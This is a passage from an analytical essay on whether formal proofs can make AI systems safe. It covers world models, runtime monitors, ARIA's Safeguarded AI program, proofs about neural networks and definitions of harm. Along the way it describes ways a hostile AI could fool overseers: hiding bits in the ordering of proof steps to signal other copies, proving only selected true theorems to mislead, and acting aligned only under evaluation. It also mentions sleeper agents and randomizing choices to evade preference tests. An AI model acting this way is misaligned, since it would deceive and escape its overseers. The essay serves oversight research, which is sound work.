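The plan needs models of everything it protects. Tegmark and Omohundro assert that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems. Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful. In their framework, a verifier shows that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, or limits the probability that it won't, and they rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

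- Level 0: no explicit model.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret.
- Level 2: a learned source of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world.

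The world model inside a JEPA planner would be at Level 1. An overseer could mix levels by using a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people near the robot.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases a world model will be easier to understand than the AI system. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. But people invented chess and can list all its rules, whereas nobody has a comparable list for a hospital or a city.

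### Missing models and missing data

Andrew Dickson's first objection to both proposals is that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered bugs in the software, not the landing as a whole or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so removing every bug would leave the other 80%.

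He also objects that science has no adequate model of the most serious threats. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating years of interaction between the virus and the body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and most are more complicated.

Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state of the system it predicts. Google researchers worked for years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that the laws of physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

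Human behavior adds another kind of complexity. To prove that a chatbot's answers would never spread misinformation, its developers would have to model everyone who might read them and whatever those readers might do with them. Even a true answer can mislead people when someone repeats it out of context.

Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time. AI systems have become far better at proving theorems, but a human-level system would only add more experts to modeling and measurement problems that have occupied experts for decades. Finally, a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one the proof describes. Its circuits may contain a defect or a hidden back door, so somebody has to keep inspecting it.

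### Narrower claims and conservative designs

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant to predict the effects of arbitrary DNA. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considered safe, and the proof would show only that the synthesizer can't make anything else. This requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. It is also narrower than the claim in their paper, that design software would produce only what is provably safe for people. Dalrymple and colleagues describe both the narrower version, a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and the broader one, an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. Dickson's biological objections are strong against the agent but hardly affect the synthesizer, although the synthesizer's safety still depends on the board's list.

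Proofs about physical barriers also depend on some protection against tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the secret keys a machine needs. Such a guarantee would require a model of the ways someone might break in. That model would be difficult to make complete, but it would be much smaller than a model of biology.

Omohundro replies more broadly that engineers already cope with a complicated world by designing around what they can't predict. Chip designers follow conservative rules so that complicated physical effects don't change what the chip does. Similarly, people could design new systems to be easy to verify instead of having to prove things about existing ones. This is a good answer for a factory or a laboratory, but it helps less on public roads and doesn't help with voters, because engineers don't design how voters behave.

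*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's suggestion that a proof of safety could lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem accurate within certain limits, and that a specification could require the AI system to stay within those limits. Future discoveries in physics are probably a minor problem. A more serious one, which other critics have pointed out, is that scientists can't in practice derive even the freezing of water from the fundamental laws without using experimental measurements. The accuracy of the models engineers rely on therefore depends on the accuracy of those measurements.

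A further objection applies even when no physics or biology is involved. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it is much harder to prove that the program can't harm other software. The program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program could reach, including any undiscovered bugs.

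### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind don't solve the problem of showing that an AI system is safe but have "just moved it around a bit", because developers must instead show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. He still wants formal verification to be part of a wider set of methods.

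Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge them. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the beliefs more likely to be true.

Moving the problem to the world model is worthwhile when the model is simpler than the AI system and can be reused. For example, one measurement of the distance to the wall is enough to check every move. If every new plan needs a new world model, the overseer has to redo the threat modeling each time, and the proof adds to that work.

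Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. However, a model that works for the AI system may be useless to an overseer. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable. A successor system without language could not explain its own model. The overseer also could not accept a world model that the system supplied with its proof, because the system could choose one in which its plan looked safe. People would therefore have to control the assumptions as well as the statement to be proved.

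### Proving a claim for many models

One partial remedy is to prove the property for a set of models. The engineers in the first example could assume only that each step multiplies the distance by some factor between 0 and 0.9. V then falls by at least 0.19x² at every step, so the certificate covers worn parts, a heavier load and gentle slopes. It doesn't cover the hill, where the factor is 1.1. If they extended the range that far, the proof would fail, and they would learn that the controller might not work there.

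Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. Suppose a robot travels at 1 meter per second and needs one second to stop. Its designers assume only that nobody moves faster than 3 meters per second, so they don't have to predict where anyone will walk. The gap between the robot and a person can shrink by no more than 4 meters while the robot brakes. If it starts braking as soon as someone is 4 meters away, it will stop before they can collide.

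To meet the guarantee, this robot would barely move in a busy corridor. The guarantee also assumes that the robot detects everyone at a distance of 4 meters, which is false if somebody steps out of a doorway in front of it. A larger set of models protects against errors in numbers that the designers thought to include, but not against factors they left out.

Another remedy is to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the property will hold in the real world with a probability of at least

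(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and a controller takes ten steps a second. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability is about 96.5% for an hour and about 42% for a full day. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless, but the proof can't show that.

Someone also has to justify the value of ε. A long run of random tests without an error would support it only for conditions like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should expect conditions to change.

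### Monitoring the model while the system runs

Engineers can also check the world model during operation. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into a monitor, with a proof that the monitor is correct. Before the machine runs, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting point is safe. While the machine runs, the monitor tests whether the model allows a step from the previous measured state to the latest one. If so, the proof also covers the latest state. Earlier monitors of this kind checked the controller's decisions, while ModelPlex can also check whether the physical world has responded as the model predicts.

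On the hill, the monitor would test whether each step reduced the distance to at most 0.9 of its previous value. A machine that started at 1 meter and then measured 1.1 meters would fail after one step. It would still be 0.9 meters from the wall, and a backup system could apply the brakes.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state engineers can't observe completely. It shows that a monitor detects a violation of the model at the earliest possible moment, and that, according to the model, the system could have recovered if a fallback had intervened when the violation began. The fallback therefore depends on its own assumptions, such as that brakes hold on a slope. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses ModelPlex in a study of safety rules for self-driving cars. A fallback for a car needs careful design, because just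 switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous.

Monitoring is the best of these remedies for unexpected conditions, since engineers don't have to know in advance why the model might fail. But a monitor can check only the variables that the model contains and the sensors measure. A planner could keep all of these variables within the permitted limits while causing harm that nobody was measuring. Monitoring also requires enough time to recover after an alarm. Smith noted in 1985 that people learn from their actions only if they can survive their mistakes. If a virus had already been released, an alarm would come too late.

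### ARIA's turn toward software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple originally directed. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The program was meant to show that AI could work under such guarantees in the physical world, such as when balancing an energy grid.

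ARIA has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he canceled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialized AI because general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. According to the program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped its second call for physical applications in favor of cybersecurity. With £22 million, it now funds eight cybersecurity projects on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android devices.

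Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also gives up one of the program's political aims, which was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and doesn't say that modeling the physical world was too hard. The early physical projects are continuing to their planned end, and Ammann hopes to return to areas such as energy and medical devices. But for now, most of the new evidence will concern software, whose world model is comparatively easy to write. HACMS, an American military research program, is a good precedent. Its formally verified components withstood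 sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a new call for cybersecurity projects that offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. In addition to using proofs, the call will have a separate team with AI tools attack each product. The attackers may find an assumption that was left out of a proof. For scientific subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. They could then show that the parts of an epidemic model agree with each other, but not that a real epidemic will follow the model.

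### From a chip to an election

How much a proof can tell an overseer depends on how completely people can describe the part of the world that her question concerns.

| Claim | What the model must describe | What a proof could show |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's logic adds numbers correctly | Switches with two states | The design gives the right sum for every input |
| Nobody can log in without a valid password | The software and the messages an attacker can send | No sequence of messages gets around the login |
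| A robot arm stays out of a marked zone | The arm's motion, sensor errors and brakes | The arm stays out under a stated range of conditions |
| A self-driving car never hits anyone | Road users, weather and whatever the sensors might miss | The car avoids collisions if others behave within stated limits |
| A DNA sequence is harmless | Human biology and the ways people might use the sequence | A synthesizer makes only sequences on an approved list |
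| A policy won't change who wins an election | Millions of voters and their reactions | A forecast follows from assumptions about voters |

Even the first two claims depend on physical assumptions. A factory can produce a faulty copy of a correct chip, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. People can reduce these risks by testing the chips and protecting the machines. For the robot arm, they can measure how well the model fits and monitor it during use.

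The claims about the car and the DNA sequence are harder because the proof establishes something narrower than what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who asks whether the sequence is harmless learns only that it is on a list, and has to decide whether to trust the board that compiled the list.

None of the remedies works well for the election. If the model allows every voter to choose freely, it includes every possible result, so no useful conclusion follows. Narrower assumptions would have to come from polls and past elections, but voters might behave differently this time because of the policy or because they had seen the forecast. People would then disagree about the assumptions themselves. Proving that a program adds up the recorded votes correctly would be much easier, but it wouldn't show how the policy had influenced the votes.

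## What a valid proof or program reveals about intent

Suppose an overseer has a good model of a chemical plant. She asks two AI systems for a program that controls a valve, with a proof that the pressure in a tank never exceeds 10 bar. One system's goal is to run the plant safely, while the other's is to get people to put it in charge of more plants so that it can one day shut them all down. Both return identical programs and proofs, and the checker accepts them.

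She can use the program, because the proof holds whoever wrote it. But premise 5 also requires her to express what matters about a system's intent, and the proof contains no information about that. If she initially thinks a system is equally likely to be either kind, and both kinds would return this proof 90% of the time, then receiving it leaves the probability at 50%. The proof would be evidence only if the two kinds returned it at different rates, and a system seeking her trust has good reason to return it. A hundred valid proofs in a row would show that the system is good at proofs, but not that she could let it run a plant unchecked.

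### What the specification leaves open

The system's intent matters more when the request gives it more freedom. If the overseer asks for the two prime factors of 8,051, smaller one first, the only correct answer is 83 and 97, and she can check it by multiplying. A hostile system could refuse to answer, but it couldn't choose a different correct answer that better served its goals. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a very powerful system can't fake safety by proving a false theorem, and their argument is most convincing in cases like this. But most requests have many correct answers, and the system's goals can then determine which one the overseer gets.

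A system may be able to choose which true statements to prove. Suppose two designs for a plant each have three serious faults, and the overseer asks for any theorems that would help her decide between them. A system that prefers one design can prove only the other's faults. Every theorem is true, but together they mislead her. If she can think of the right statements, she can prevent this by demanding a proof or disproof of each one for both designs.

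Programs have further freedom because a specification restricts only what its preconditions and postconditions mention. A program that schedules hospital appointments might have the precondition that all dates are real and the postcondition that no doctor sees two patients at once. The program could respond to the date 31 February by sending patient records to an outside address, and the proof would still be valid. A sandbox without a network connection would stop the records from getting out, but it wouldn't stop the program from giving the earliest appointments to patients of one insurance company, which doesn't violate the postcondition.

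The system can also choose among valid proofs of the same statement. If a proof has ten places where two steps can come in either order, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to write it. By picking one of them, the system can send 10 bits of information to anyone who knows the prearranged code, whether a person or another copy of the system. A hundred such proofs could carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text.

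If the overseer keeps the proof on an isolated machine and releases only the checker's verdict, each answer carries at most one bit of information, provided that its timing reveals nothing. The AI system can use that bit to send a message only by sometimes failing to prove something it could have proved. This method works for proofs because people may need to know only that the statement is true, but it doesn't work for programs or plans, which people have to use with all the choices the system made in writing them.

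### Stating a goal as a theorem

An overseer could try to avoid these problems by asking for a proof about the system's intent, but "this system has goal G" has no definition that everyone accepts, unlike "this list is sorted." This is true whether the system consists of ordinary code or of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Certificates for controllers don't supply a definition, because they describe what a machine will do, not why.

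One possible definition is that a system has goal G if it always takes the action that best achieves G. By that standard, every system has countless goals. A robot that always turns left perfectly achieves the goals of turning left and of never turning right. Different goals can also produce the same behavior for as long as anyone is watching, which is a more serious problem. *returning to arc*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, describes an AI that wants people to deploy it as widely as possible and so would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation.

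Another definition would require something inside the system that represents G and steers its choices. Researchers don't agree on what would count. A researcher at ARC points out that examining a network one neuron at a time would not reveal deception, because deception depends on how the parts interact.

It may also be possible to hide a system's inner workings. According to the same researcher, most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble any program so that practical analysis of the finished code would reveal only which outputs it gives for which inputs. If two systems behaved identically but had different goals, an overseer couldn't tell their scrambled versions apart. ARC therefore wants to follow a network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms, which would require access to the training process as well as the finished system.

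### What Rice's theorem rules out

The overseer could ask about a program's behavior instead of its goals, for example whether it ever sends a message to an address outside an approved list. However, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem applies to any property of input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack.

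No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a forbidden message, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Suppose the algorithm existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its messages blocked and then sends a forbidden message if P halts. The new program would send the message exactly when P halts, so we could use the algorithm to determine whether P halts.

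Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program sends no messages if it only adds two numbers and then stops. An overseer can also refuse to run any program that arrives without a proof, as in proof-carrying code. She will reject some harmless programs, but she doesn't need a test that works on every program.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited length, because someone could in principle try every input. A network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, which a computer can check quickly. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model acts as an agent that can write programs and extend its own memory without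 limit.

### Proofs about neural networks

Most proofs about networks concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Suppose a tiny network calculates 2a − b from two measurements of an image and reports a stop sign if the total is above 1. For one image, a is 1 and b is 0.5. If each measurement can change by up to 0.1, then a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 0.6, so 2a − b is at least 1.2 and the network still reports a stop sign.

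A verifier can carry such ranges through a larger network layer by layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), classical exact methods work only for small to medium networks, while newer methods can handle larger ones by dividing the problem into cases. These proofs usually cover only inputs close to a particular one, so they don't establish what the network does in general.

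In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved claims about the accuracy of neural networks over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,000 weights. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but they wanted a shorter proof based on how the network works.

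The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The network's structure also makes it unnecessary to check most inputs. Instead of checking (12, 7, 40, 25), one can check simpler inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and repeat one of the others, such as (12, 12, 40, 25) and (7, 7, 40, 25). If the network is right about all of these, it must be right about the original.

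| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations based on how the network works | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs guarantee less because they must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, the individual errors were small. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks, which have many more parts.

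Their method can prove a bound on any formally defined score. It could therefore apply to intent if somebody could define a score for having the wrong goal, but accuracy on a sorting-like task is very different from such a score.

Later researchers extended the approach to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned tasks such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, and obtained guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained and formally analyzed a layer that earlier work on addition networks had treated as a black box.

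People had to devise these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes activity in many layers of a model with one list of features. The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. The method gave meaningful bounds within one kind of layer, but none for the full model. The paper also reports early signs that interactions between features could help detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. These measurements are closer to what an overseer wants to know about intent, but they are not proofs.

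Other work from 2026 aims at narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a short symbolic explanation exactly describes a small circuit inside a transformer, and explicitly does not attempt to verify whole language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how a transformer's attention can change when its input changes slightly.

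If researchers found a feature that meant "deception", an overseer could ask for a proof that it never becomes active. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that such features usually come from a stand-in network that imitates part of the model, and that their labels summarize the inputs that activate them. In one example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen indicated its dangerous meaning. After a slight rewording, the most active features indicated workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

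Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far the stand-ins can differ from individual layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The verifiers can't yet handle the full model. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

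### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case estimates might avoid accumulating worst-case errors. ARC, which funded their project, has been developing such estimates since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed a framework for "heuristic arguments".

Suppose a network causes an accident only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If nothing is known about how the conditions are related, a proof can establish only that the accident rate is at most one in 1,000, because they might always occur together. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that they are independent, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone then shows that the same word in the input triggers both conditions, the estimate rises. The estimate is more useful to an overseer than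 the proven bound, but it can be wrong.

ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analyzing its weights, even if it has never done so in a test. This could expose a model that behaves well only because it is being trained. Developers would have to define the catastrophe, but not what it means for the model to have a bad goal.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that its researchers now judge an estimate by whether it beats running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Their main success so far, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), is for a simple kind of network with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with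 less than a hundredth of the operations. They could also estimate some probabilities that were 100 times too small for sampling to measure well. ARC has since announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms.

These networks had not been trained, so they had no goals to detect. Trained networks are much harder to understand. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the larger network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

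ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good answer for the wrong reasons, which would come closest to testing the model's intent. But nobody has yet stated this goal as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

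### Asking a system about its goals

A system can describe its goals in words, but the description may be false. Both systems in the chemical plant example could write that they want the plant to run safely, so the overseer would again get the same answer from each.

But unlike the proof, the answer gives her something to question. She can ask why the system chose a particular valve setting and what it would do if she replaced it. She can also ask separate copies the same questions and compare their answers with each other and with what the system does. A system's words sometimes reveal something it had no need to mention. OpenAI's auditors, for example, learned from a model's written reasoning that it had remembered a fix instead of working it out.

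Suppose under such questioning a lying system contradicts itself 88% of the time and an honest one 30% of the time, since honest systems make mistakes too. If the overseer starts with a 50% probability that the system is lying, a contradiction raises it to about 75% and consistent answers lower it to about 15%. Questioning is useful because lying makes contradictions more likely. A more capable liar would contradict itself less often, and if its rate fell to 30%, its answers would reveal no more about its intent than the proof did.

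With a system that has no language, the overseer can look for similar evidence in its choices. She could set ten tasks, each with two valid designs that serve her equally well, where one design would give the system access to more computers. A system choosing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the design with more access all ten times. Ten such choices would therefore be strong evidence of a preference, even though a checker would accept every design. A system that recognized the test could hide its preference by choosing at random.

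## Goals that nobody has formalized

Even an overseer who was certain of a system's intent would have to specify what she wanted from it. Premise 5 therefore also assumes that people can state their goals in a form a checker can use. Many goals have not been stated this way, and how likely that is to change depends on the reason.

### Why a specification may be missing

Some goals could be formalized, but nobody has done it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent carrying out a social science research project. Its instructions might not forbid calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing about the most surprising one, only because researchers take that rule for granted. If 200 subgroups show no real effect, about ten will still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A specification could require the agent to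 list its subgroups before opening the data, and a checker could compare the list with a log of the agent's calculations.

In other cases, people disagree about the goal. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, which some people think harms the patient and others don't. People also disagree about tipping, since leaving no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Either view is easy to write as a formal rule, but no single rule will match what everyone means by harm.

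People can also agree about cases without being able to state the rule they are applying. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a researcher who wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with "clear methodological flaws". Experienced researchers might agree about most of the studies, but any list of flaws they wrote down would probably be incomplete, and it would not settle how serious a flaw has to be to rule a study out.

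Better provers would help most when a goal remains unformalized because nobody has done the work. They could quickly show that a draft specification contradicts itself or allows something absurd, and its writer could then fix it. When people disagree about the goal, a prover can derive what follows from each side's rule. This may show that the two sides disagree about fewer cases than they thought, but it can't determine which rule to adopt. For goals that people recognize on sight, a prover can search for odd cases that satisfy a proposed rule. People can reject those cases and revise the rule, but they have no way to know when they have finished.

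### Two definitions of harm

Harm is hard to formalize because people disagree about what it is and often judge it case by case. Laws still rely on the word; according to Beckers and colleagues, the proposal for Europe's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is a number for how well off the person is, the harm is the expected value of

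max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)

An action that leaves the person better off than the default therefore causes no harm.

Under the causal definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues, the person must end up below a default level of well-being, and choosing the action over some alternative must have caused this outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, one asks what would have happened under the alternative, and may hold some other facts as they actually were.

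Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that half of all patients survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

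The counterfactual definition matches the doctors' judgment. If survival counts as 1, death as 0, and no treatment is the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.10.

Under the causal definition, the two treatments are equally harmful if the options are treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment, and survival is the default level. A patient who dies after treatment 1 was harmed if treatment 2 would have saved her. Treatment 1 fails for 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. A patient who dies after treatment 2 was harmed if treatment 1 or no treatment would have saved her, which is also true of 16% of patients. The definition matches the doctors' preference only if the model compares each treatment solely with no treatment.

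The counterfactual definition does worse in another case. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so the refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, and the counterfactual harm is zero. The causal definition lets one hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have lived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

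Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which holding a fact fixed gives the wrong answer. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a second one would have killed him if the officer had attempted a rescue. The officer's choice made no difference. But if one holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the causal definition implies that the officer harmed him. Richens and colleagues' extended definition lets the person building the model choose which effects of an action to hold fixed. It can give the intuitive answer for both the drone and the officer, but Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets people tailor the result.

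### What a proof about harm would have to assume

Both definitions need a default, and people can dispute that default and which options belong in the model. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its design assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. It steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. Compared with doing nothing, the counterfactual harm is zero. Under the causal definition, the car harmed Bob, but its manufacturer can reply that the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both accidents if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, the manufacturer loses its excuse, and if alerting him is the default, the counterfactual harm is no longer zero. A prover could derive each verdict from its model, but the two sides disagree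 about which model to use.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can lead in a circle. They invent three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
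| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could keep switching forever, from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

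The circle arises because this doctor ignores how much each patient gains or loses and changes the baseline with every comparison. Richens and colleagues account for the size of the harm, and if they use the same default throughout, each treatment gets a single score, so no circle is possible. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which are 3.5 for all three options. This also avoids circles, but it can't distinguish the two treatments that both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

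Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is more serious for an overseer who wants a proof. A patient in a trial receives only one treatment, so nobody observes what would have happened to her under another. Trials of treatments 1 and 2 would both show survival rising from 50% to 80%, which is consistent with any counterfactual harm between 0 and 0.20 for either treatment. The values of 0 and 0.10 depend on the story about cures and allergies, so a proof would have to assume that story, which survival data from the trials could not confirm.

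An imperfect definition can still be useful. Richens and colleagues applied their definition of harm to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole and found that a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. Doctors might well agree about that dose even if they disagree about the drowning soldier.

### Listing bad outcomes

An overseer can list outcomes she wants to prevent instead of defining harm. She might ask for a proof that a drug-prescribing program never exceeds the maximum dose or gives patients a drug they have a recorded allergy to. Both requirements are easy to formalize, but the program could still prescribe treatment 2, because the patients that treatment kills have no recorded allergy.

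A list of what a system may do works better than a list of what it may not do, because anything its writers forget is blocked instead of allowed. For example, a DNA synthesizer could make only approved sequences. This approach is practical when a short list covers most of what people need, which is less likely for a general planner.

A listed outcome can also be a poor substitute for the harm people had in mind. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or it can cancel the investment and return her $80. Suppose she requires at most a 10% chance of ending up in debt. The chance is about 16% if the assistant does nothing and 14% with the extra $10, so only canceling meets her requirement, and it costs her $20 on average. Richens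 and colleagues similarly find that an assistant that maximizes the average return minus a penalty for variance won't choose the free $10, whatever the size of the penalty. Alice might care more about losses the assistant causes than about losses from the market, but neither the requirement nor the penalty distinguishes between them.

### Using a classifier as the specification

For goals that people recognize on sight, developers can use a classifier trained on labeled examples as the specification. An overseer can check a single plan by running the classifier on it. A proof would be useful for a broader claim, such as that the classifier would approve every plan a program can produce. Even with that proof, a plan could fail to meet the goal if the classifier misjudged it.

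The classifier's errors matter more when a system searches for plans that the classifier approves. Suppose the classifier approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A search that covers a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass, and the system may select one of them for other reasons.

Richens and colleagues prove a more specific limit on any fixed score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including scores learned from human feedback. Suppose doctors mark deaths after treatment 2 as worse than deaths after treatment 1, so a system learns to prefer treatment 1. The manufacturers then change both drugs, and now treatment 1 causes the fatal allergy while treatment 2 is merely ineffective for some patients. Survival is still 80% with either drug, so the system still chooses treatment 1. Under mild conditions, for every such score, some change of this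 kind would make the preferred action needlessly harmful by the counterfactual definition. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, and developers could collect new labels if they noticed one, but they couldn't detect it from survival figures alone.

### Proofs that ask people for judgments

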